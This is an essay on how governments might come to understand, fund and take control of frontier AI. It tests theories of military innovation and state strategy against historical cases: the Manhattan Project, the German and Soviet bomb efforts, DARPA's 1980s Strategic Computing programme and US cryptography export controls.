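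Scholars of military innovation disagree about what breaks these routines. Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) argues that armed forces rarely reform themselves. Civilian leaders leave the military alone in quiet times and step in when a foreign threat frightens them, often with help from dissenting officers. Stephen Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1991) gives civilians much less credit, arguing that in peacetime, respected senior officers have to back a new way of fighting and create career paths that let younger specialists in it become generals. The two also disagree about Britain's air defences before the Second World War. Posen emphasizes the role of ministers, while Rosen emphasizes that of the air force.

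For AI, Posen and Rosen differ mostly on speed. If Posen is right, a scare about Chinese AI could lead the White House to force changes on the armed forces within a year or two. If Rosen is right, change would take most of a generation even after a presidential order, because officers who have built their careers around AI would first have to reach the top. Promotion lists would then be better evidence of change than speeches. Both theories concern change inside the armed forces, so they are little help in predicting whether a frightened government would also want to run a private AI lab.

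Under the "adoption capacity" theory in Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), how readily a new way of fighting spreads depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation must change to use it. Organisations find that change hardest when the innovation threatens what they think their job is, or the status of their leaders. Project Maven, a US programme that uses AI to analyse drone video, met little resistance because it threatened no prestigious job. The X-47B, a drone designed to take off from and land on aircraft carriers by itself, went unfunded, which Horowitz attributes to bureaucratic resistance. We should therefore expect an air force to welcome AI that helps its pilots and be slow to adopt AI that replaces them, even if its generals sincerely describe AI as the future of war. The defence analyst Paul Scharre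 similarly told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI takes up only about 1% of the US defence budget, and that the real contest with China is over whose organisations can adopt it.

Cost could either speed or slow the spread of military AI. Training an advanced model takes a lot of computing power, but running it takes far less, and software is easy to copy. Horowitz reasons that military AI will spread quickly if it comes from commercial products, leaving whoever had it first with little advantage. If it depends on secret military research, or on computing that only the richest can afford, early leaders will stay ahead.

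The theory explains failures better than it predicts them, because it's hard to measure an organisation's capacity to change before it has tried. In a debate on the scholarly forum H-Diplo about which terrorist groups adopt suicide bombing, critics objected that Horowitz had used an organisation's age as a proxy for its flexibility, and proposed size instead. Horowitz's article on AI also covers only narrow systems, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo. An AI that could do most staff work might help with the reorganisation that adopting it requires, which would weaken the main obstacle to adoption in the theory.

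### If rivalry decides, understanding may not matter

All these accounts give officials' beliefs or their offices an important role. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works on AI governance at Google DeepMind, has defended "military-economic adaptationism", a view that needs neither, at least in the long run. Dafoe told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a technology only opens a door, and "it's military economic competition that forces us through". On this view, every group can ignore a new technology at first, but once one group gains an advantage by using it, the others have to copy that group or lose resources to it.

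A technology can spread among armies even if nobody understands it. In a hypothetical group of ten armies, nine ignore AI for planning supplies. The tenth gets it by accident because a contractor included it in a software update, and finds that it can move troops at half the cost. Its neighbours adopt the technology or fall behind. Fifty years later most surviving armies use it, and a historian might wrongly credit their governments with foresight. This explanation goes further than Vinge's argument against bans, in which governments saw the advantage they would be giving up.

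The theory predicts which technologies will spread but not who will own them, since rivalry could push a state either to take over its labs or to leave them alone. A state may also neglect a useful technology for years before a rival exploits the neglect. In the same interview, Dafoe says that a great deal depends on particular people at pivotal moments, and gives this as a reason for advising a lab's leaders from inside the company. Both claims can hold if competition sets the long-run direction and individuals affect the form and the timing, since a difference of even three years could matter enormously with AI.

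Ding and Dafoe offer a rough formula for judging which technologies deserve a leader's attention: strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization. Importance is military or economic usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that the companies or military services involved don't take into account. Nationalization here means how far those effects help or hurt one country relative to its rivals, not state ownership. Because the factors multiply, a technology that scores near zero on any of them isn't strategic. Infantry platoons need machine guns, for example, but machine guns don't need a president's attention because most countries can easily make or buy them.

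The formula gives reasons to treat AI as strategic. Training a frontier model is expensive enough to keep most competitors out, its benefits could reach many industries, and it depends on chips from very few suppliers. But published research and downloadable models cross borders, which lowers the third factor. Connor Wright, summarising the paper in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021), concludes that AI is less strategic than people may think. The formula is advice to officials and doesn't predict that they will follow it. Ding and Dafoe find that the United States repeatedly misidentified strategic technologies during its rivalry with Japan in the 1980s and 1990s. They also note that US export rules define "strategic" by military use. Officials who use that definition will probably recognise AI's military importance sooner than its economic importance.

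Jeffrey Ding's work suggests that the spread of a technology into ordinary workplaces may matter more than who invents it. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, reviewed in *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), argues that countries rise by spreading general-purpose technologies through many sectors, rather than by dominating a few leading industries. *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024) argues that assessments of China rely too heavily on who produces new inventions. On this view, officials will notice AI but focus on who has the best model, when they should ask whether hospitals and small manufacturers can use a good one. According to The Wire China, the book argues that political leaders are fixating on the wrong things in the AI race.

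If Ding is right, a government that seized the leading lab could gain prestige but leave the country poorer than it would otherwise have been, by slowing AI's spread. But the argument relies on past technologies, none of which could do the research needed to improve them. If AI could speed up AI research tenfold, as in the AIR-10 threshold, officials would have good reason to care who reached that point first.

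### Where the theories collide

Kingdon, Jervis and Posen can all explain a long period of neglect followed by a large response, but they disagree about what is missing during the neglect. In Kingdon's theory, officials lack an opening to act, so someone who wanted them to act sooner would keep a bill ready. In Jervis's, officials aren't yet convinced that the technology matters, so that person would arrange a demonstration that nobody could explain away. In Posen's, officials don't yet see a sufficiently frightening rival, so that person would show the White House what China has built.

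Allison, Rosen and Horowitz expect existing organisations to absorb much of the response. This could happen even if leaders change their minds suddenly. A president could announce a national AI project that soon becomes a line in the Energy Department's budget and a dispute over who gets the chips. Aschenbrenner's Covid analogy applies much better to the announcement than to the dispute that follows.

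Horowitz's and Dafoe's views are more compatible than they seem. A powerful state can fail to adopt AI because its generals resist, as Horowitz fears, and rivals can then overtake it, as Dafoe would expect. Competition among states can therefore favor governments that understand AI without ensuring that any particular government does. So even if Dafoe's theory is right about the next hundred years, it is a poor guide to what the US government will do in the next five.

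The theories explain least about the last step in many forecasts, in which the state takes over decisions from a company. Kingdon's theory can explain how a takeover plan reaches the president, and Allison's can explain which departments will fight over it, but neither explains why a president would approve it. Ding and Dafoe's formula doesn't require a government to own a technology that it considers strategic.

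## The atomic bomb: how officials were persuaded and how scientists lost control

People who expect a government AI project, Aschenbrenner among them, often have the Manhattan Project in mind. The case deserves close study because most of the records are now public and they cover the whole process, from officials first hearing of a technology to a state running it. Physicists had to convince governments to spend a fortune on a weapon nobody had built. Most of those who succeeded then found they had little say in what the government did with it.

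### From a letter to a decision, 1939–1942

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, discovered that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Each split releases energy and a few more neutrons, which might split more atoms in a chain reaction. But only a rare form, uranium-235, splits readily enough for a bomb. It makes up 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it is very hard. A bomb's practicality therefore depended largely on its critical mass, the smallest amount of uranium-235 that would explode. A rich country might be able to build and deliver a bomb that needed kilograms, but no factory could make tons of uranium-235 and no aircraft could carry a bomb that heavy.

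The American armed forces heard about this early but weren't interested. Henry Smyth writes in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's account of the project, that physicists approached the Navy in March 1939. Neither the Army nor the Navy offered any money, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, appealed directly to President Roosevelt by helping draft Einstein's letter of 2 August 1939. In it, Einstein told Roosevelt that extremely powerful bombs were conceivable and that Germany might be working on them. Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street economist and a friend of Roosevelt's, presented the case in person on 11 October. According to the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter*, Roosevelt was at first noncommittal and worried about finding the money, but was persuaded over breakfast the next morning.

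Roosevelt agreed to set up a committee. Chaired by Lyman Briggs, the head of the National Bureau of Standards, it reported within weeks that a bomb was possible. The first government money, $6,000 in February 1940, supported the chain-reaction experiments of Szilard and Enrico Fermi at Columbia University (*The Manhattan Project*). The sum now looks absurdly small, but it was a defensible response to a frightening possibility with no known size, cost or date. In a memorandum to Briggs of 26 October 1939, Szilard had proposed an experiment with about 100 tons of graphite and conceded that nobody could forecast with any assurance whether it would work.

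In June 1940 Roosevelt put the committee under a new research organisation led by Vannevar Bush, an engineer. According to the Department of Energy's *Early Uranium Research*, Bush removed the committee's military members, barred foreign-born scientists from joining it and blocked further publication on uranium. This ruled out formal membership for Einstein, Szilard and Fermi, who had raised the alarm, eighteen months before the United States entered the war.

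The estimate that officials needed came from Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham who had time to think about uranium partly because Britain wouldn't let enemy aliens work on radar. In March 1940 they calculated that the critical mass of pure uranium-235 was about a pound. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) finds that figure far too low but the analysis fundamentally sound. They wrote one part of their paper for physicists and another for officials, in plain language that a minister could follow without knowing any physics. In the plain part of *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, they compared the explosion to 1,000 tons of dynamite and expected it to destroy life across the centre of a big city. They wrote that no shelter would give protection and that the best defence would be a threat to reply with the same weapon.

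The British government set up a group of scientists, the MAUD Committee, to check the idea. By July 1941 they had concluded that ten kilograms would be enough, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years. Churchill approved a British project in August, though he said he was personally "quite content with the existing explosives". The Churchill Archive's *Winston Churchill the atomic bomb* attributes his decision to fear that German scientists were working on a similar weapon.

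Washington took longer, mainly because Bush was not yet convinced. He already had a draft of the MAUD report from London in July, as the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* makes clear, but a review by the National Academy of Sciences had just disappointed him. His deputy, James Conant, had even argued for shelving uranium work until the war was over. A well-known story overstates the importance of Briggs's safe, where he had put the MAUD papers without showing them to his committee. The physicist Mark Oliphant discovered this when he flew over from Britain after weeks without a reply. The Nuclear Museum tells how he then took the case to the physicist Ernest Lawrence, who helped it reach Bush. A September 1941 remark by Conant, quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward* (2014), shows that he changed his mind because his colleagues now had plans for "a definite, highly effective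 weapon".

Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* shows that Roosevelt approved only research that day, although popular accounts often treat this as the decision to build the bomb. Bush was to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, then come back before anyone started production. A review led by the physicist Arthur Compton reported in November that the critical mass lay between 2 and 100 kilograms and that separating enough uranium would cost $50–100 million. Roosevelt replied in January 1942, six weeks after Pearl Harbor, with a short handwritten note advising Bush to keep the report in his own safe. He approved full-scale plants on 17 June 1942. By the end of 1945 the project had cost about $2 billion.

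### Which argument worked

A feasibility estimate, a trusted go-between, fear of a rival and the war itself could each explain why funding rose from $6,000 to $2 billion. Comparing when each appeared gives a rough test. Fear and a trusted go-between were both present from the start. Roosevelt backed the first research because he wouldn't risk Hitler being the only one with such a bomb, and Sachs was the go-between. Together, these two factors produced a committee and a small grant.

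By October 1941 officials also had an estimate of the bomb's weight, a delivery date and a way of dropping it. The United States wasn't yet at war, so Pearl Harbor can't explain Roosevelt's approval that month, although it explains much of the speed with which research led to factories. The estimate was probably the main thing that persuaded officials, and most of the money was probably released because of the war. The estimate had to be small enough for the bomb to fit in an aircraft, and it had to come from people Bush believed, because after 1940 persuading the US government mostly meant persuading him. It didn't have to be accurate. The top of Compton's range was fifty times the bottom, and Frisch and Peierls had been badly wrong.

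Nobody in Washington had seen a demonstration, either. Roosevelt approved the plants more than five months before Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first chain reaction, on 2 December 1942. This counts against the view, common in forecasts about AI, that governments will commit only after a visible shock. But it is weaker evidence than it seems, because physicists could calculate an explosion from a theory that other physicists accepted and could check. AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting what a model will be able to do before they train it, so officials have more reason to wait and see.

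### The same physics in Berlin and Moscow

The German army took over Berlin's Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics soon after the war began and put one of its own physicists in charge. Walker (2005), in *Eine Waffenschmiede?*, used documents from Russian archives to reconstruct what the scientists there told officials. On 5 December 1941 Army Ordnance asked them when a weapon would be ready and whether it could decide the war. A report the following February estimated that a weapon would need perhaps 10 to 100 kilograms of explosive, close to the range that Compton had given Bush three months earlier. The Americans went ahead on Compton's estimate, but Army Ordnance concluded that neither side would win the war with nuclear weapons and handed the project to a civilian research council.

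On 4 June 1942 Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, gave a lecture to Albert Speer, the armaments minister, mostly about reactors for producing energy. In the text that Walker prints, Heisenberg said it didn't seem impossible to one day obtain explosives a million times more powerful than any in use. He also warned that American laboratories were working hard on the problem, and that atomic energy might suddenly prove decisive if the war lasted several more years. Accounts differ on what he told Speer about timing. According to HistoryNet, he said the technical preparations alone would take at least two years with maximum support, while GHDI, a collection of German historical documents, gives three to five years for a bomb. Speer kept funding the research at a modest level. Roosevelt approved the American plants thirteen days after the lecture.

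Historians still argue about why Heisenberg didn't press harder. HistoryNet's explanation is that he didn't understand how a bomb worked. In a conversation that British officers secretly recorded in August 1945, he guessed that the Hiroshima bomb had contained 900 kilograms of uranium-235, many times the real amount. The journalist Thomas Powers argued instead that Heisenberg killed the project on purpose. Walker's documents fit neither account neatly, because they show scientists who knew of two routes to a nuclear explosive, told officials about both, and became more ambivalent as the war went on. The Nuclear Museum quotes Speer's later remark that "the physicists themselves didn't want to put much into it". Speer had an interest in sharing the blame, but it is also true that no one with Bush's standing was asking Hitler for factories.

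Even so, Germany is a poor example of officials failing to understand. German officials considered the bomb, decided it would take longer than the time they thought they had, and spent their money elsewhere. Army Ordnance was right that a bomb would come too late for the war in Europe, which ended two months before the first American test. The army also gave up an institute it had already taken over, so a state can give up control of research when officials lose interest in the result.

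Bush's ban on publication inadvertently alerted a Soviet physicist to the American project. Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing new work on nuclear physics, inferred that there was a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942. Maslov had already written to the defence commissar in February 1941, urging him to start military work on atomic energy despite criticism from leading Moscow scientists. Flerov's letter probably wouldn't have been enough by itself, according to the New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, *Stalin and the Bomb*. Soviet intelligence had by then obtained a copy of the MAUD report. Another review of the book credits Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, with first drawing Stalin's attention to the Western plans. Beria also worried that the British papers were a plant.

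On 28 September 1942, with the Germans deep inside the country, Stalin's government ordered uranium research to resume. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025) present this as a great strategic decision in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*. All three work at the institute that grew out of the project, and their own figures show how few resources the project had. Igor Kurchatov, its scientific head, began with 20 kilograms of uranium, two lathes and 30,000 roubles, and in 1944 the laboratory still employed only about 100 people, including support staff. In a letter to Beria on 29 September 1944, Kurchatov called the situation "completely unsatisfactory".

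On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin's government created a committee under Beria to run all Soviet atomic work (*State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op*, 1945, Wilson Center Digital Archive). Kurchatov could now have anything he asked for, and the first Soviet bomb exploded on 29 August 1949. The Soviet response is much closer than the American case to what AI forecasters mean by a warning shot, but it's hard to tell how far Hiroshima changed Stalin's beliefs and how far the end of the war freed the resources. A leader can also doubt that a weapon wins wars and still devote almost unlimited resources to getting it. Stalin said after 1945 that the bomb wasn't militarily decisive, but according to Holloway, he feared above all that Washington would use its monopoly to dictate the postwar settlement.

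### How the Army came to run the project

In December 1941 scientists still directed the American work. Smyth lists seven men in charge, nearly all scientists or engineers. Above them was a small policy group that included the vice president, the secretary of war and the Army's chief of staff, with Bush and Conant as its scientific members.

Bush and Conant themselves recommended bringing in the Army, because university laboratories couldn't build factories the size of towns. The Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942, General Leslie Groves took command in September, and by the following spring the Army had taken over the main research contracts too. Bush chaired the committee that supervised Groves, so the scientists who had become administrators kept much of their influence, but the scientists in the laboratories lost far more of theirs.

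At Hanford, in Washington State, the chemical company DuPont took charge of building the reactors that would make plutonium, another bomb material. This angered the Chicago physicists who had worked out the science. Their design had about 1,500 fuel tubes, but DuPont's engineers insisted on room for 2,004. In September 1944, the first reactor kept shutting down because a by-product of the reaction was absorbing neutrons, and using the extra tubes solved the problem. In this case, the physicists' loss of control over engineering helped the bomb project.

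Groves's main tool was compartmentalisation, the rule that people should know only what their own job required. It was meant to stop spies, but it also kept most of the workers separating uranium in Tennessee from objecting to the bomb, because they didn't know they were helping to make one. Scientists who did know couldn't freely discuss their doubts with colleagues at other sites.

The scientists did win one important argument. Groves and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the new weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, first planned to put its scientists in uniform. Two senior physicists, Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, objected, and the laboratory opened in 1943 under a civilian contract with the University of California. Oppenheimer also ran a regular colloquium where staff discussed problems from across the laboratory. Groves accepted both arrangements because he couldn't build the bomb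 without the scientists who wanted them. Szilard was easier to do without, and in the autumn of 1942 Groves tried to have him interned as an enemy alien, but Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, refused.

### The decision to use it

Many of the scientists had joined to beat Germany. One of them recalled in the U.S. Army's official history that in the early days "we spent little time thinking about the possible effects of the bomb". By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that there was no German bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left for that reason, but almost everyone else stayed. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Turn Back the Clock*, Einstein, who never worked on the project, later said he "would have never lifted a finger" had he known that the Germans would fail.

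The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had as much prestige as any scientist alive, tried to persuade Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, in the hope of an agreement to control it. When Bohr met Churchill on 16 May 1944, Churchill spent part of the meeting arguing with his own science adviser and sent Bohr away without having taken in the proposal. Roosevelt was much friendlier when he met Bohr in August. In September, however, he and Churchill signed a private memorandum that rejected the idea and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities, to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians.

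James Franck, a Nobel laureate, and six colleagues at the Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, tried official channels. In a report completed on 11 June 1945, they argued that the United States would lose public support abroad and set off an arms race if it made a surprise attack on Japan. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of international observers. The proposal went to four physicists who advised Stimson's committee on the bomb: Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton. They answered on 16 June that they could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war, and that scientists had no special competence in political and military questions. Stimson's committee had already recommended, at the start of June, using the bomb against Japan without warning.

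Szilard then circulated a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen the surrender terms and refused them. Seventy people at the Chicago laboratory signed the version dated 17 July. It went through Army channels and reached Stimson's office on 1 August, while Truman was away. Truman apparently never saw it.

Scientists disagreed among themselves about how to use the bomb, so this was not simply a contest between scientists and soldiers. A poll of 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory that July offered five options. The most popular, with 46%, was a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. Another 15% wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way would be most effective. Only 13% chose either of the two options that ruled out military use in the war. Officials who wanted scientific support for using the bomb could find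 it, and compartmentalisation kept most of the scientists' debate from reaching them.

Yet the dissenters were more accurate on one important forecast. Franck's group expected other countries to have bombs within a few years, while many Western soldiers and politicians thought the Soviet Union would need much longer. According to The New York Review of Books, many scientists knew better because they had met their Soviet colleagues.

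### Civilian control after the war

Scientists had the most influence when they campaigned in public. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have left the armed forces with a large role in atomic energy. Bush, Conant and Oppenheimer supported it, but younger scientists from the wartime laboratories lobbied Congress and the press against it, and the bill stalled. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, put atomic energy under a commission of five civilians, advised by a committee of scientists.

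The Act put civilians in charge, but it didn't give scientists control or make the work open. It gave the government ownership of bomb material and the plants that made it. It also made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, unless the commission decided otherwise. The Act cut Britain off from nearly all further cooperation, even though British scientists had done so much to persuade Washington and Britain had merged most of its effort with the American one in 1943.

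The government later overruled its scientific advisers on the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. After the first Soviet test, it had to decide whether to rush the bomb's development. The commission's scientific advisers met under Oppenheimer in October 1949, and all eight members present opposed a crash programme. Six wrote that the country should never produce the weapon, while Fermi and Rabi wanted it to hold back only if other countries promised to do the same. Three of the five commissioners also opposed going ahead at that point. Truman ordered the work to continue on 31 January 1950, after asking his advisers whether the Russians could build one and hearing that they could. Edward Teller, Lawrence and other physicists had lobbied hard for the bomb, so Truman was siding with some scientists against others.

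Oppenheimer lost the debate over the hydrogen bomb and was then punished for his position. The commission suspended his security clearance in December 1953 and held a hearing the following April and May. The charges cited both his opposition to the bomb and his left-wing friendships of the 1930s and 1940s. On 29 June 1954 the commissioners voted four to one against him, with Smyth, who had written the official account of the project, dissenting. The majority based its decision on his character and associations, not his advice, but scientists who worked for the government could reasonably conclude that giving unwelcome advice was dangerous. The Department of Energy cancelled the decision in December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death.

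Over these years the government deferred to scientists most when it needed their work and couldn't get it elsewhere. In 1943 the scientists kept their laboratory civilian and retained much of the technical direction of the weapon. They did not control the decision to use it in 1945, and the 1950 decision on the hydrogen bomb went against them. Their one large political victory came in 1946, when they could speak openly and Congress was still undecided.

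### How far the comparison with AI holds

| | Atomic bomb, 1939–1949 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | The US government, almost from the beginning | Mainly companies, their investors and their customers |
| Who had the expertise | Universities, whose staff the government could recruit for the war | Mostly private labs, which pay far more than governments do |
| Secrecy | A publication ban from 1940, and no public debate before Hiroshima | Labs guard their best models, but everyone knows the race is on |
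| Civilian demand | None for the bomb, and no reactor yet sold electricity | Businesses and the public already use the same models |
| Ease of copying | The Soviet Union had detailed American designs and still needed four years | Anyone who steals a model's weights and has enough chips can run it |

The difference in who paid damages the analogy most. By Anderson-Samways and Delaney's test, the Manhattan Project was plainly a government-led project, because the state could start or stop the work and kept the product. But it wasn't a nationalization, because there was no bomb company to nationalize. DuPont built and ran Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. A frontier AI lab, by contrast, has shareholders, lawyers and other uses for its staff. We can learn from the bomb's history how a president treats a weapon the state already funds, but almost nothing about how a president would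 take one from an unwilling company.

Civilian demand makes a takeover even harder. When the Army took charge of uranium, hardly anyone outside the laboratories noticed. If it took over a frontier lab and withdrew its models from sale, thousands of businesses would complain immediately. The government could avoid this by taking control of only the most dangerous models or uses, but that would be soft nationalization rather than a second Manhattan Project.

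The risk of copying, however, strengthens the case for state security at the AI labs. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Kurchatov's team still had to check it, find uranium, make very pure graphite and build reactors. Kovalchuk and colleagues estimate that espionage saved about a year. Stolen model weights would spare a thief most of the equivalent work, though the thief would have to steal the next model too. This is also a reason to doubt that a government project would preserve a monopoly for long. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years, even though a rival needed mines, reactors and separation plants to end it.

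AI researchers have a clear advantage over Franck and Szilard because they can argue in public before the government decides. They can also take their skills to another employer, which gives them the kind of bargaining power Rabi and Bacher had. They might therefore win terms about secrecy, working conditions or testing if officials moved to take over. They are much less likely to keep a say in how the state uses a finished system. The scientists of the 1940s were at least as hard to replace, but their power declined once they had handed over a working weapon.

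We can't estimate from this history how likely a government is to take control of AI. Writers pick the Manhattan Project as a precedent because it became famous for producing a bomb. They would rarely think of a technology that officials studied, funded for a while and then left alone. The American, British, German and Soviet decisions also aren't independent cases, because the governments were all fighting the same war, a single British report influenced three of them, and the Soviet Union copied much of its first bomb from the United States.

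## Cases where officials overreacted, missed the danger or failed to keep control

In 1983 the US government decided that AI mattered both for war and for economic rivalry with Japan, and it spent a billion dollars on the technology over the next ten years. Unlike the atomic bomb, the AI it wanted could not yet be built. Over roughly the same years, the government also tried to keep control of cryptography, a technology that worked very well, but it eventually lost that control.

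### Paying for machine intelligence in the 1980s

The alarm began with the Fifth Generation project, which Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched in 1982. It was a ten-year effort with the country's computer makers to overtake Western computing. The machines were supposed to work out what a user wanted and do it, using logical inference on many processors at once. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

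American companies responded to the Japanese project by forming a research consortium in Texas, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme called Strategic Computing. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the programme that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, says that many in Congress found the Japanese project more alarming than the Soviet Union. It also calls the project a lever for getting research money from the government. The politicians who voted for the money may well have been frightened, and the people asking for it had little reason to reassure them.

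Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to fund better chips, computer designs and AI software together and see what became possible. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, thought Congress and the armed forces would pay only for things they could picture. In its October 1983 plan, DARPA therefore promised a driverless reconnaissance vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-planning system for the Navy. The vehicle would travel 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, steering by landmarks. DARPA's planners estimated that it would need an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human specialists) that could run 7,000 rules a second, when existing systems ran 50 to 100. According to an earlier draft of the plan, success depended on technological breakthroughs, which could not be scheduled.

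In 1983 many experts were more sceptical about AI than officials were, whereas in most forecasts about AI the experts see what is coming and the officials don't. Computer scientists generally welcomed DARPA's money but doubted its claims, and they treated the exaggeration as DARPA's problem. The few who campaigned against the programme objected that AI was too unreliable to put in charge of weapons. An official who hears only from grant applicants may therefore overrate a technology even when the applicants doubt its promise.

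DARPA had spent about $1 billion on its Strategic Computing programme by the time it ended in June 1993, and had not achieved machine intelligence. It had cancelled the autonomous vehicle and the pilot's assistant. Machine vision and general-purpose expert systems had fallen well short of their goals, although speech recognition met or beat its targets and the Navy got two planning systems it could use. Roland and Shiman also report a claim that a logistics program called DART was useful enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify all the programme's spending on AI.

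The Japanese project had ended a year earlier. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reproduces a New York Times report from June 1992, when the Japanese government was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners. In *Japan's technology policy*, Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) reply to the critics that the project was basic research and was never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive. If they are right, Washington mistook a research programme for an industrial attack, but if this was an excuse made up afterwards, the Japanese officials had misjudged the technology themselves. Even Treleaven's favourable *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* picks out the planning as the most valuable part.

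Probably few of the officials who doubted AI in the 2020s were drawing directly on this experience. DARPA never announced that Strategic Computing had failed, Congress never asked for an accounting, and staff turnover wiped out much of the agency's memory of the program. Funding and enthusiasm for AI did fall, in one of the slumps that researchers call AI winters, and DARPA moved its money from machine intelligence to fast computers for scientific problems.

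The programme also shows officials overrating AI without trying to take it over. DARPA set the goals and funded the work, while universities and companies carried it out and stayed independent. This is weak evidence about what a government would do with AI that works, because there was very little worth seizing in the 1980s.

### Losing control of cryptography

Until the 1970s, the US government had a near-monopoly on cryptography, the making and breaking of codes. Its armed forces and intelligence agencies did almost all the work, above all the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Then IBM developed a cipher that became the government's Data Encryption Standard in 1977, and academics invented public-key cryptography. In this system, each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps secret a second key that unlocks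 it, so strangers can write to each other securely over an open line. The NSA accepted that the academics had seen nothing classified but still regarded the technique as classified.

In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer, giving only his home address, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that papers at its coming symposium might break arms-export law. The symposium went ahead, but professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would back them legally. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) also reports that the NSA's director denied any attempt at suppression and that a Senate committee found Meyer had acted on his own.

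Official secrecy orders followed. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device. Six months later the Patent Office told him that he could go to prison for two years if he described the device to anyone except federal agents. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they had hoped to sell. Newspapers reported both cases, and the government lifted the orders in 1978.

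The NSA also wanted legal power over the research itself. According to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005), the government hoped to make cryptographic work secret from the moment anyone produced it, as the Atomic Energy Act did for nuclear weapons. (Whitfield Diffie co-invented public-key cryptography.) A study group that included the NSA's general counsel rejected compulsory review. It proposed a voluntary process in which authors could send the NSA a paper when they sent it to a journal, and could ignore the reply. By 1982 about 46 papers had gone through this process. The NSA saw a security problem in two, and everyone involved was satisfied with how those were settled.

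Wallerstein thought the arrangement would be hard to copy. Cryptography then had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA understood the work thoroughly but still worried that a single "blockbuster" paper could slip through. AI has far too many researchers and papers for a similar system to work the same way.

The government had much more success controlling products. The law classed encryption as a munition, so a company needed a separate licence for each foreign sale and had to name the final customer. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad. They could build a stronger version for Americans, but that was expensive, and foreign buyers would then know they were getting the weaker one, so many companies sold the weak version everywhere. The export rules held back encryption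 inside the United States, where Congress had never restricted it.

Much of the dispute was about key length. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In 1992 the NSA agreed to quick export approval for certain products with keys of up to 40 bits, which allow about a trillion values. A personal computer of the time could try them all in about a month. The 56-bit Data Encryption Standard was about 65,000 times harder to break. But even weak encryption was a nuisance to the NSA if enough people used it, because the agency's listening equipment had only a fraction of a second to select which messages to record.

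That year AT&T announced a telephone that would encrypt calls. The White House responded in April 1993 with the Clipper chip, which would encrypt calls strongly but let police with a court order get the keys from federal agencies. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) records that virtually every written comment on the proposal opposed it. The government adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard in February 1994, but hardly anyone wanted it. In 1996 the administration tried again, proposing that private companies hold the keys. It also offered to let firms export 56-bit encryption products for two years if they promised to build in a way to recover keys.

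By then the export rules were failing too. Philip Zimmermann's free encryption program, PGP, had spread around the world, and MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could read. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann and dropped the case in 1996. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued for the right to publish an encryption program online, and a federal judge in California ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. A judge in Washington dismissed a similar suit. Bernstein won again on appeal, but the appeals court withdrew its opinion so that it could rehear the case, then never reheard it, so the constitutional question stayed open.

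In 1999 five House committees approved a bill to free encryption exports, although the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* notes that their versions partly contradicted one another. In September the Clinton administration announced that it would relax the rules itself, keeping control of them in a way that a new law would not have allowed. Under the regulations of January 2000, key length no longer mattered much for exporting products on general sale.

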